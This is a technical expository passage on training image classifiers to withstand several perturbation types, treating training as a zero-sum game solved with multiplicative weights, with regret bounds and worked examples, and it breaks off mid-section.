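# Robust training against several perturbation types with multiplicative weights

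## Several kinds of perturbation as a game between two players

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. In use, it may receive images altered by camera shake, frost on the lens, compression or deliberate tampering, unlike the clean images in its training data. Training on altered images helps, but often only with the kind of alteration used in training. A developer who needs one system to cope with several alterations therefore has to decide how much of the training to devote to each. One way to decide comes from game theory, which treats training as a game between two players. A learner produces models, and an opponent uses an update called multiplicative weights to shift weight towards the alterations that currently do the most harm. The resulting collection of models has a proven bound on its loss under the worst alteration.

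### Classifiers, losses and altered inputs

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average over the data is the error rate. Neural networks usually train on a smoother loss, the cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. We write ℓ(x, z, y) for the loss of a model x on an input z with correct label y. Ordinary training adjusts x to make the average loss over the data low.

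A perturbation type is one named way of changing an input. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provides a widely used list of 15 types in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression), with five levels of severity for each type. None of these depends on the classifier, so simulated fog changes a photograph in the same way whichever network classifies it.

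Other perturbations do depend on the classifier. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel of an image by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction raised the network's loss. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way. They then trained a network of the same kind on a mixture of clean and altered images, recomputing the alterations as the network changed, and the error on altered images fell to 17.9%. Training on inputs altered to raise the loss is called adversarial training. They noted that the procedure could be seen as learning to play an adversarial game.

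Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

min over x of E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(x, z + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes below a certain size. The computation alternates between the two parts. The inner maximisation alters each training image in several small steps that raise the loss, bringing the total change back into S whenever it falls outside. The outer minimisation then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. Such an attack is also a perturbation type, but it can choose any change in S, whereas blur follows a fixed procedure.

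Training on one type of perturbation often carries over badly to another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 categories. The networks beat human observers on the distortion they were trained on, but not every network could handle a similar one. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts each pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person, yet a network trained on the first fell to chance level (one in 16) on the second.

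Networks trained against one kind of attack also do worse against another. In *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained one network against changes to pixels and another against changes to the image's discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns. The pixel-trained network classified 44.0% of images correctly under pixel attacks and 27.3% under transform attacks. The transform-trained network classified 51.9% correctly under transform attacks and 11.8% under pixel attacks.

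Training against one type of attack can even reduce accuracy against others. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) took an already robust network, trained it further on one attack type at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy against every type. In total, the losses exceeded the gains. Training against attacks of bounded size tended to help against attacks that imitate snow, fog or blur, but most training against those attacks reduced accuracy against the bounded ones.

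Larger and newer models are still much more vulnerable to some perturbations than to others. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models that take both images and text, under 49 perturbation types. One of them, Molmo2-8B, answered 88.4% of the questions in a visual benchmark correctly on clean images. About nine in ten of the mild perturbations lowered its accuracy by a point or less, but the worst setting lowered it by 33.9 points. Averaged over nine models, a mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points and a severe loss of brightness by only 1.6. How bad an image looks is therefore a poor guide to how much training effort a perturbation needs, which is a fair argument for measuring the losses and using them to set the weights.

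### The minimax objective

Fix a family of m perturbation types. Let L_i(x) be the average loss of model x over the data after type i has changed every input; if type i is an attack, L_i(x) already contains the attacker's inner maximisation. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, scale these losses to lie between 0 and 1 and state the aim as

min over x of max over i of L_i(x)

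The inner quantity, max over i of L_i(x), is the worst-type loss of x. The motivating example is character recognition, where photographs contain rotated letters and patterned backgrounds, while low-resolution scans contain pixel noise.

The obvious alternative to the minimax objective is an average over perturbation types. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur at roughly their real-world frequencies, and a developer who knows those frequencies can train on that average directly. The minimax objective suits a developer who does not know them, or who cannot accept a system that fails whenever it is foggy, even if fog is rare.

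There is a second way to write the worst-type loss, and the whole method rests on it. Let w = (w_1, ..., w_m) be a list of weights on the types, none of them negative, with sum 1. Then for every model x

max over i of L_i(x) = max over w of [ w_1 L_1(x) + ... + w_m L_m(x) ]

The right-hand side cannot exceed the left, because a weighted average of numbers is never larger than the largest of them. It equals the left because w can put all the weight on the worst type. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, attribute the equality to the expression being linear in w. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use it for groups of training examples instead of perturbation types. They explain that a linear function over the set of all weightings has a maximum at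 one of the corners, where all the weight is on a single type.

The rewritten problem can be used for training because, for fixed weights, the weighted sum is an ordinary training loss. Each training step draws a type i with probability w_i, perturbs the next batch of images accordingly, and updates the network as usual. Training only on the currently worst type makes all the weight jump to a single type, which Wang, Zhang and their co-authors note makes learning unstable in practice. Changing the weights gradually avoids these jumps.

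### The game and its value

In this game, a learner chooses a model to lower the loss, and a weighting player chooses a probability for each perturbation type to raise it. The learner is whatever training routine is in use, and the weighting player is a rule that updates the m weights. The weighting player is distinct from the attacker in adversarial training, which crafts a single altered input.

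Both players care about the same number with opposite signs, so whatever one loses the other gains, which makes the game zero-sum. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) represents such games as a table of losses, with one row for each choice of one player and one column for each choice of the other. A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over rows or over columns, and the loss is then the expected loss. Mixing matters in rock, paper, scissors, for example, because any pure strategy loses to the right reply, while a player who picks each sign with probability one third wins as often as they lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

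Suppose that training can produce three models, A, B and C, and that the family contains blur, noise and rotation.

| Model | Blur | Noise | Rotation | Average over types | Worst-type loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| A or B, each with probability 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

A developer who minimised the average loss over types would choose A or B and accept a loss of 0.5 on noise or on blur. C is mediocre on both but has the lowest worst-type loss of any single model, at 0.4. Mixing the two specialists, A and B, does better. If a fair coin decides which of them classifies each input, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3 on blur, the same on noise, and 0.2 on rotation.

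No mixture has a worst-type loss below the 0.3 achieved by the even mix of A and B. Suppose the weighting player chooses the weights (1/2, 1/2, 0). The weighted loss is then 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C, so any mixture of the three has a weighted loss between 0.3 and 0.4. A mixture's worst-type loss is at least as large as its weighted loss, so every mixture has a worst-type loss of at least 0.3. The weights are therefore a certificate that the even mix of A and B is optimal.

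Equal weights of one third on each type prove a weaker bound. They give A and B a weighted loss of about 0.27, so they rule out only mixtures with a worst-case loss below 0.27. The best certificate puts no weight on rotation because every model has a loss of 0.2 on it, and moving weight there would help the learner.

That the two sides meet at 0.3 is no accident of the numbers. Write L(P, w) for the expected loss when the learner draws a model from the distribution P and the weighting player uses the weights w. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928, states that in every finite zero-sum game

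min over P of max over w of L(P, w) = max over w of min over P of L(P, w)

The learner commits first and the weighting player replies on the left side, and the order is reversed on the right. By the theorem, the order makes no difference when the players use mixed strategies. Both sides then equal the game value, here 0.3, which is the lowest loss the learner can guarantee on the worst perturbation type when it may choose its model at random.

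With pure strategies, the order of play does matter. If the learner must choose one model first, its best choice is C, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.4. If the weighting player must choose one perturbation type first, its best choice is rotation, which gives a loss of 0.2, because the learner can answer blur with A or noise with B and lose only 0.1. When both players can mix, the learner can guarantee an expected loss below 0.4, the weighting player can force one above 0.2, and the two values meet. A neural network has in principle infinitely many possible parameter settings, so the finite statement doesn't cover it, but Freund and Schapire note that most of their results carry over to infinite sets of choices under very mild additional assumptions.

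The figure of 0.3 holds only if the weighting player does not know which model the learner has drawn, though it may know the probabilities of drawing A and B. An opponent who saw the result of the draw would answer A with noise and B with blur, and the loss would be 0.5 every time, which is worse than C. Weather and camera faults meet this condition because they do not depend on the draw. But the mixture does not guarantee a loss of 0.3 against an attacker who can find out which model is about to answer.

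### The worst type and the worst change to each example

The order of averaging over the data and choosing the worst perturbation also matters. Suppose a test set has two photographs, one of a cat and one of a lorry, and a classifier gets both right when they are clean. It misreads only the cat under blur and only the lorry under noise. The error is 50% under either perturbation, so the worst-type loss is 50%. But if someone can choose the perturbation separately for each photograph, they can blur the cat and add noise to the lorry, which raises the error to 100%.

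This larger number is the worst-per-example loss, also called the union loss: for each example take the largest loss over all types, then average over the data. If ℓ_i denotes the loss on a single example after perturbation i, then always

max over i of E[ℓ_i] ≤ E[ max over i of ℓ_i ]

On every example, ℓ_i is at most the largest of the m losses, so the average of ℓ_i is at most the average of those largest losses. This holds for every i, including the type with the highest average loss, which proves the inequality. The two sides are equal when a single type is the most harmful on every example.

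The worst-per-example loss is also at most m times the worst-type loss, because losses are never negative and so the largest of m losses is at most their sum. The example of the cat and the lorry reaches this limit with m = 2.

Which of the two measures a developer should care about depends on who or what picks the perturbation. Fog affects every picture from a roadside camera alike, so the natural measure there is the error on the worst type. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, argue that for security the natural measure is the error against an adversary who picks the worst perturbation for each input. Wang, Zhang and their co-authors also place the maximum inside the average when they turn to training against several attacks. In the game, the weighting player then chooses new weights for every image, whereas the minimax objective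 above allows only one set for the whole data set.

Awasthi and his co-authors measured both quantities on the same networks, with six attack types. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 39.1% under the worst single attack and 36.2% when any of the six could succeed on each image, so the attacks mostly succeeded on the same images. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the two figures were 57.6% and 35.9%. A guarantee on the worst type would not have given a useful bound on the second MNIST figure, because six times the worst-type error of 42.4% exceeds 100%.

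## 1996 to 1999: Multiplicative weights and the averaged solution of a game

A game with three models and three perturbation types is small enough to solve by hand, and linear programming solves much larger ones. Neither helps much with neural networks, because the table would need a row for every network that training could produce. In 1996 Freund and Schapire showed how to solve a game by playing it many times. One player adjusts its probabilities after every round, the other replies to them, and the averages of their choices approach optimal strategies. After each round, the adjusting player needs only the losses that its own options would have produced against the opponent's latest choice, not the whole table.

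### From weighted votes to repeated games

The update rule comes from a method of pooling predictions. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) considered a forecaster who must answer yes or no in a long series of trials and can consult a pool of prediction algorithms without knowing which are good. If one algorithm is never wrong, the forecaster can follow the majority and drop every algorithm that errs. Each mistake by the forecaster then removes at least half of the remaining algorithms, so a pool of 16 leads to at most four mistakes. This method fails if every algorithm sometimes errs, because it eventually drops them all.

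The Weighted Majority Algorithm gives every member the same starting weight. In each trial, the forecaster follows the side with more total weight, and each member that was wrong has its weight multiplied by a fixed factor below 1. If the best of N members makes k mistakes, the forecaster makes at most a constant times (log N + k) mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth assume nothing about how the trials arise, so the bound holds even if someone designs the sequence to make the forecaster fail.

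Bringing that constant close to 1 requires randomness. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) explain in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* that a forecaster who always follows the heavier side may make about twice as many mistakes as the best member, and that no deterministic rule avoids this factor of two. Picking a member at random, with probability proportional to its weight, avoids it. A forecaster who does this is playing a mixed strategy, so the method extends easily to games.

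Freund and Schapire took that step by replacing the pool with the rows of a game, and mistakes with losses between 0 and 1. In each round, the player draws a row with probability proportional to its weight. The player then learns what every row would have lost against the opponent's move and multiplies each row's weight by β raised to the power of that loss, for some β between 0 and 1, so rows with larger losses keep less of their weight. Over many rounds, the player's average loss comes close to that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

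Freund and Schapire credit James Hannan and David Blackwell with algorithms from the 1950s that have comparable guarantees, and report that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine independently proposed an algorithm equivalent to multiplicative weights. The guarantee for multiplicative weights holds against any opponent, including one who sees the player's probabilities before moving. Robust training needs this because the learner has access to the current weights before it trains.

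### The rule for the weighting player

Freund and Schapire's player wants a low loss, so it lowers the weight of rows with high loss. The player that weights the perturbation types wants a high loss instead. Arora and colleagues handle such cases by treating a gain as a negative loss. This only changes a sign in the update, so a perturbation type gains weight when the latest model has a high loss on it.

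Play starts from equal weights, w_1 = (1/m, ..., 1/m). In round t the learner receives w_t and returns a model x_t with the lowest weighted loss. The weighting player measures the loss of x_t on every perturbation type and sets

w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i} · exp(η L_i(x_t)) / Z_t

where Z_t is whatever number makes the new weights sum to 1. The step size η is a positive number that controls how strongly the weights react, and it corresponds to β = e^(−η) in the original version. With η = 0.5, a type on which the model loses 1 has its weight multiplied by about 1.65 before the rescaling, and a type on which it loses 0.1 by about 1.05.

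Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so after any number of rounds, the weight of type i is proportional to exp(η × total loss on type i so far), regardless of the order of the losses.

The weighting player's regret after T rounds compares what it collected with what it would have collected by betting on a single type throughout. Writing L(x, w) for the weighted loss of x,

regret = max over i of [ L_i(x_1) + ... + L_i(x_T) ] − [ L(x_1, w_1) + ... + L(x_T, w_T) ]

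### The regret bound

For losses between 0 and 1, the regret of this rule is at most

ln m / η + ηT / 8

whatever models the learner returns. *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi, proves the bound for a player who minimises losses. The proof below is its mirror image, and works by following the sum of the weights before any rescaling.

Let v_{t,i} = exp(η × total loss on type i before round t), and let V_t be the sum of v_{t,i} over all m types. At the start every total is zero, so V_1 = m. The probability of type i in round t is v_{t,i} / V_t. One round therefore multiplies the sum by

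V_{t+1} / V_t = w_{t,1} exp(η L_1(x_t)) + ... + w_{t,m} exp(η L_m(x_t))

The right-hand side is the expected value of exp(ηX), where X is the loss of x_t on a type drawn at random with probabilities w_t. A classical inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding bounds its logarithm. For any random X between 0 and 1,

ln E[exp(ηX)] ≤ η E[X] + η²/8

The 8 comes from a bound on variance. The second derivative of the left-hand side with respect to η is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution, and a quantity confined to an interval of length 1 has variance at most 1/4. Integrating this bound twice gives η²/8.

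Here E[X] is L(x_t, w_t), the weighted loss that the weighting player collects in round t. Adding up the T rounds gives an upper bound on the final sum:

ln V_{T+1} ≤ ln m + η [ L(x_1, w_1) + ... + L(x_T, w_T) ] + η²T/8

For a lower bound, note that V_{T+1} is a sum of positive terms and so is at least as large as any one of them. Take the term for the type with the highest total loss:

ln V_{T+1} ≥ η max over i of [ L_i(x_1) + ... + L_i(x_T) ]

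Put the two bounds together, divide by η and rearrange, and the result is the stated bound on the regret.

A small step size η makes ln m / η large, because the weights take many rounds to move away from their uninformed starting point, while a large η makes ηT/8 large, because the weights change too much in response to each new model. The sum of the two terms is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln m / T). The total regret is then at most √((T/2) ln m), or √(ln m / (2T)) per round, which goes to zero as T grows. A player with this property has no regret, as *Zero-sum Game + Boosting* (Abernethy and Zhang, 2018) defines it.

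Freund and Schapire's 1996 proof also tracked the sum of weights, but replaced the exponential curve with a straight line lying above it. The argument is shorter, but the bound is looser, at √(2 ln m / T) + ln m / T per round. For three perturbation types (m = 3) and 100 rounds (T = 100), their bound is 0.159 and the later one is 0.074. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi state that the later bound cannot be improved.

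The bound depends on the number of types only through its logarithm. Reducing the bound to 0.05 takes 220 rounds with three perturbation types and 542 with the 15 corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich. Halving the bound, however, takes four times as many rounds, and with 15 types a bound of 0.01 needs more than 13,500. These are large numbers if each round requires training a network from scratch.

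The best step size depends on T, which a developer may not have fixed in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi let the step size shrink as √(8 ln m / t) in round t, which roughly doubles the bound but keeps it valid for every T. They also show that regret is smaller when the best single option earns little. For the weighting player, this happens when the models have low losses even on the worst type. Suppose there are 15 types and 1,000 rounds, and the models' average loss on the worst type is 0.05. The general bound is then about 0.037 per round. The refined bound is about 0.019, provided the developer can set the step size based on the total loss on the worst type.

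### Averaged play solves the game

A bound on the weighting player's regret would be of little interest to a developer if it concerned only the weights. But when the learner answers each w_t with the best model for it, the same bound covers the models. Let P̄ be the averaged ensemble, which draws one of x_1, ..., x_T with equal probability, and let w̄ be the average of the weights w_1, ..., w_T. Write R for the weighting player's regret per round, and suppose for now that the set of models is finite. Then

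min over P of max over w of L(P, w)
≤ max over w of L(P̄, w)
= (1/T) [ L(x_1, w_1) + ... + L(x_T, w_T) ] + R
≤ min over x of L(x, w̄) + R
≤ max over w of min over P of L(P, w) + R

The first inequality holds because P̄ is one of the mixtures included in the minimum. The equality follows from the definition of regret, because the ensemble's worst-type loss is the highest total loss on any type, divided by T.

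The next line holds because x_t is the learner's best reply in each round, so its weighted loss is no higher than that of any fixed model x. Averaged over the rounds, the learner's loss is therefore no higher than the loss of any model x under the average weights w̄. The last inequality holds because the maximum is over all weightings, including w̄, and because a learner who knows the weights gains nothing by mixing.

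The chain shows that the learner loses at most R more by committing first than by replying second. It can never lose less, since a player who replies second can always repeat the strategy it would have committed to. R goes to zero as T grows, so the two losses must be equal, which is von Neumann's minimax theorem. Freund and Schapire believed this proof was new. In *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, Koehler (2026) gives it with the sharper error term √(ln m / (2T)), and Abernethy and Zhang's version works for a player following any no-regret rule.

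Stopping partway along the chain gives two statements about a finite number of rounds. If v is the game value, then

worst-type loss of the averaged ensemble ≤ v + R
lowest loss any model can achieve under the average weights ≥ v − R

So the ensemble is within R of the best possible mixture, and the average weights are a certificate, accurate to within R, that no mixture does much better. The ensemble contains at most T different models, however many training could have produced. The error term also doesn't depend on the number of possible models, which helps when the models are neural networks.

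The weighting player only has to update m numbers, while the learner has the harder task of finding the best model for any weighting. Arora and colleagues call a procedure that does this an oracle. They measure the work of solving a game by the number of oracle calls, which is on the order of ln m / ε² for an error of ε. Training a network is not guaranteed to find the best model, a problem that work from 2017 addressed with approximate oracles.

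### A hundred rounds with three models

The three models in the running example have losses on blur, noise and rotation of (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) for A, (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) for B and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for C, and the game value is 0.3. Suppose the weighting player uses η = 0.5 and the learner chooses A whenever A and B tie.

In round one, all three weights are 1/3. A and B tie for the lowest weighted loss, at about 0.267 against 0.333 for C, and the learner picks A. The weighting player multiplies the weight of blur by e^0.05, noise by e^0.25 and rotation by e^0.1, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Noise now has the most weight, which favours B in round two.

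| After round | Model just chosen | Total loss on blur, noise, rotation | New weights on blur, noise, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.306, 0.373, 0.321 |
| 2 | B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.344, 0.344, 0.311 |
| 3 | A | 0.7, 1.1, 0.6 | 0.315, 0.385, 0.300 |
| 20 | B | 6, 6, 4 | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 |
| 100 | B | 30, 30, 20 | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 |
| 101 | A | 30.1, 30.5, 20.2 | 0.449, 0.548, 0.003 |

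After every even round, blur and noise have equal totals again, A and B tie, and the cycle restarts with A. The learner never picks C. A's and B's losses average 0.3 on both blur and noise and 0.2 on rotation. Under any weights that these players reach, the weighted average of these losses is below C's weighted loss, so the better of A and B always has a lower weighted loss than C.

After 100 rounds the averaged ensemble contains 50 copies of A and 50 of B. This even mix is optimal, so its worst-type loss equals the game value of 0.3. With η = 0.5, the bound guarantees only that regret is at most 0.084 per round, and therefore that the worst-type loss is at most 0.384. The actual regret was about 0.017 per round, because the weighting player collected 0.283 on average and would have collected 0.3 by always choosing blur or always choosing noise.

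The average weights over the hundred rounds are about (0.436, 0.482, 0.082). Under these weights, the best model is B, with a weighted loss of 0.283, so no mixture has a worst-type loss below 0.283. Arora and colleagues point out that a single round can give a better lower bound than the average. The weights in round 99, which were split nearly evenly between blur and noise, give a lower bound of 0.2996.

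The learner has no such shortcut. Every individual model in the run, including the last, has a worst-type loss of 0.5, and only the mixture achieves 0.3. Later work on the last round's model therefore needs another way to lower its worst-type loss.

### Where the weight gathers

Descriptions of the method often say that the weights concentrate on the hardest perturbation types. The update makes this precise. Since every type starts with the same weight, the ratio between the weights of types i and j satisfies

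ln(w_i / w_j) = η × (total loss on i − total loss on j)

In the running example, each pair of rounds adds 0.6 to the total for blur and 0.4 to the total for rotation. After 100 rounds the gap is 10 and the log-ratio is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so blur has e^5 ≈ 148 times the weight of rotation. If a type's average loss stays a fixed amount below that of the worst type, its share of the weight therefore shrinks exponentially.

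Types that tie for hardest do not drive each other out. The totals for blur and noise never differ by more than 0.4, so the log-ratio of their weights never exceeds 0.2, however long the game lasts. The weight gathers on all the types that are hardest for the optimal mixture of models, in the proportions that keep the learner from gaining by specialising.

Hardness in this sense depends on what the learner does. The learner can lower its loss on blur only by accepting a higher loss on noise, whereas it loses only 0.2 on rotation whatever it does. Rotation is therefore not the harder of the two, even though A loses more on it than on blur.

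Waiting for the weights to settle on one perturbation type would be a mistake. Koehler illustrates this with rock, paper, scissors, where weights that converged to a single sign would fail badly. The theorem compares the weighting player with the best single type in hindsight, but the player can match that benchmark only by staying unpredictable among the types that tie.

The weights may not settle on one mixture either. In the running example, they keep swinging between (0.498, 0.498, 0.003) and (0.449, 0.548, 0.003) for as long as the game lasts. A smaller step size makes the swings smaller, but the weights also move away from equal more slowly. With η = 0.05, rotation would still have 23% of the weight after 100 rounds.

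*Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), Freund and Schapire's journal paper on the algorithm, gives an analysis that explains the hovering. It measures how far the current weights w are from a target mixture u by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over types of u_i ln(u_i / w_i), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the update shows that one round changes this distance by at most

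η [ L(x_t, w_t) − L(x_t, u) ] + η²/8

If the target would have collected more than η/8 above what the current weights collected in that round, the weights move closer to it. If the difference is exactly η/8, they do not move away, and if it is smaller, they may. The weights stay near a good mixture but need not converge to it.

Summing the same inequality over all rounds gives the regret bound again, with the starting distance to u in place of ln m. This distance is ln m when u is a single type, but only ln(m/k) when u is an even mixture of k types. So when several perturbation types tie for hardest, the weighting player's initial ignorance adds less to the bound, because the player has fewer types to eliminate.

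### Putting all the weight on the worst type

A simpler opponent would put all its weight on the type with the highest total loss so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) shows that this rule, called follow-the-leader, is the limit of multiplicative weights as η goes to infinity. It is a reasonable choice if the losses are independent random draws from a fixed distribution. Its regret is then at most the number of times the leader changes, and the leader eventually stops changing if one type has a higher expected loss than all the others.

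Following the leader, which means choosing the option with the lowest total loss so far, can fail badly when the losses respond to the player. De Rooij and colleagues give an example with two options. One loses 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other loses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After the first round, the leading option always loses 1 in the next round. The player therefore loses almost every time, while either option alone loses about half the time, and after T rounds the regret is about T/2.

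A learner who trains against the current weights produces this kind of sequence. Suppose we add a fourth model, D, to the running example, with losses of (0.25, 0.25, 0.2). D has the lowest loss on its worst type, and the game value falls to 0.25. Suppose also that the weighting player puts all the weight on blur at the start and whenever the totals are tied. The learner chooses A, which has a loss of only 0.1 on blur. Noise then has the highest total loss, so all the weight moves to noise and the learner switches to B. This makes the totals equal, so the weight returns to blur and the learner goes back to A.

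This continues forever. Whenever a single type carries all the weight, the specialist for that type loses 0.1 and D loses 0.25, so a learner that replies to the current weights never chooses D. The averaged ensemble's worst-type loss stays at 0.3, which is 0.05 above the game value, however many rounds the players complete. The weighting player collects only 0.1 per round, whereas always choosing blur or always choosing noise would have collected an average of 0.3 against the same models.

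Multiplicative weights starts with equal weights, under which D has a weighted loss of 0.233, compared with 0.267 for A and B, so the learner chooses D in round one. Because D has the same loss on blur as on noise, blur and noise keep equal weights, and D remains the best reply in every later round.

Fictitious play, an older remedy that George Brown introduced in 1951, keeps the all-or-nothing choices but has each player respond to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. In the example with D, the learner would train against an even balance of blur and noise and find D. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge to optimal strategies in every finite zero-sum game. Arora and colleagues describe multiplicative weights as a soft version of fictitious play that gives better options more weight, but not all of it.

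The difference in softness affects how fast the two methods converge. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2), the same dependence on the number of rounds as multiplicative weights. Experiments supported the conjecture for decades, but Yuanhao Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) constructs a game with ten options per player in which the rate is a slower t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first step. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proves that no fixed power of t works for all games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, it constructs a game with (k+1)² − 5 options per player and a rate of t^(−1/k).

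With k = 8, for example, the game has 76 options per player, and fictitious play needs about 256 times as many rounds to halve its error. Halving the bound for multiplicative weights takes four times as many rounds in any game. These constructions are extreme cases, and fictitious play reaches a rate of t^(−1/2) in some families of games, including variants of rock, paper, scissors under suitable starting conditions. But a developer who trains networks does not know what kind of game they form, which is a strong reason to prefer multiplicative weights, since its bound holds in every game.

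### Boosting as the same game

Freund and Schapire also used the algorithm for boosting, which combines many rules that are only slightly better than guessing into an accurate classifier. The rules come from a procedure called a weak learner. For any weighting of the training examples, it must return a rule with a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ, where γ is a fixed positive number.

Boosting has the same two players, but the weights are now on individual training examples. The booster is the weighting player, and it raises the relative weight of every example that the latest rule got wrong. The weak learner responds with a rule that does reasonably well under the new weights. After T rounds, the final classifier is a majority vote of the rules. The *COS 511* lecture notes by Schapire and Ravi (2013) derive this game by transposing the table from the prediction problem, so that the weights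 are on examples instead of rules.

The regret bound shows why the vote works. In every round the new rule is right on at least 1/2 + γ of the weighted examples. The booster wants that accuracy to be low, and its regret per round with n examples is at most √(ln n / (2T)). Hence on every example, including the hardest, the fraction of rules that are right is at least

1/2 + γ − √(ln n / (2T))

Once T exceeds ln n / (2γ²), this is more than one half, so the majority is right on every training example. With 1,000 examples and rules that are wrong 40% of the time, 346 rounds are enough.

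For each weighting, the weak learner only has to find a rule that beats a threshold, not the best possible rule, though a lower threshold gives a weaker guarantee for the vote. Robust training can require less of its learner in a similar way. It keeps far fewer weights than a booster, with one for each of a handful of perturbation types rather than one for each of perhaps thousands of examples.

AdaBoost, the best-known form of boosting, sets its step size in each round from the accuracy of the latest rule, so it does not require γ in advance. Its weights can be even less settled than those in the running example. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Erik Wang, 2026) constructs a training problem with 2,500 examples and eight rules on which weights that start equal never settle into a repeating cycle. This result answered a question open since 2012, and it does not contradict the convergence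 of averages over the rounds.

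## 2015 onwards: Known corruptions, and how much data the guarantee needs

The regret bound applies to losses on a fixed training set. To get low loss on new photographs as well, a developer needs enough training examples. The number needed depends on when the opponent chooses its corruption and on whether one clean photograph can be used for every perturbation type.

### Before or after the input

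In *Robust Probabilistic Inference* (2015), Yishay Mansour, Aviad Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz modelled corruption as a zero-sum game, with spam detection and hardware failures among their examples. The opponent picks one of m modification rules before it sees the input. The weighting player of the earlier sections also chooses its weights before seeing the input, because the same weights apply to every photograph.

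Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, let the opponent see the input before choosing how to corrupt it. In their example, a company decides from recorded attributes which employees deserve a bonus, and a manager alters the records to favour friends. The manager knows whose record is whose, and can round one employee's hours up and another's down. Each input has at most m corrupted versions, and the opponent picks the most harmful one for each input separately, so the learner's loss is the worst-per-example loss.

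The order of moves can change the lowest achievable error. Suppose a classifier must tell light cards from dark ones using a sensor's brightness reading, and half the cards are of each kind. The reading is normally 6 for a light card and 4 for a dark one, but the opponent can lower or raise any reading by 1.

| Card | Normal reading | Lowered | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Dark | 4 | 3 | 5 |

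If the opponent must choose between lowering and raising before it sees the card, a reading of 3 or 7 reveals whether the card is light or dark. Only a 5 is ambiguous, and half of the cards read 5 under either rule. A learner that guesses at random on a 5 therefore errs on 25% of the cards, and no learner can do better against an opponent that picks its rule by tossing a coin. An opponent that sees the card first can lower every light card and raise every dark one, so every card reads 5 and the error is 50% however the learner was trained.

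Feige and his co-authors also worked out the lowest possible error for a learner that can use any prediction rule. They draw a graph in which an edge joins two inputs with different labels if the opponent can turn both into the same corrupted input. In any set of edges that share no endpoints, the opponent can force one error per edge, so its best strategy comes from the largest such set, called a maximum matching. The learner's best strategy is to accept errors on a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of inputs that touches every edge, and get all the other inputs right. For the cards, one edge joins light to dark, so the learner has to accept errors on one of the two kinds.

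An opponent that moves second is equivalent to one that moves first with a much longer list of rules. Each rule picks one of the m corruptions for every possible input, so |X| inputs give m^|X| rules. For example, ten inputs with three corruptions each give 59,049 rules.

Both models assume that the learner knows the possible corruptions. *Robust inference and local algorithms* (2015), a survey of this early work, describes the fixed, known class of modification functions as the main limit on the opponent. Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, studies an opponent that also chooses the clean inputs and their labels. The learner may know only that the true set of allowed perturbations is one of a finite number of candidates. The bounds on its mistakes then grow with the logarithm of that number.

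### A weight for every example and corruption

A single list of m weights is too coarse to model an opponent that sees each input. The earlier classifier misread a cat only under blur and a lorry only under noise. Its error is the same under both types, so a player that weights types keeps blur and noise at equal weight and never exploits the difference between the two photographs.

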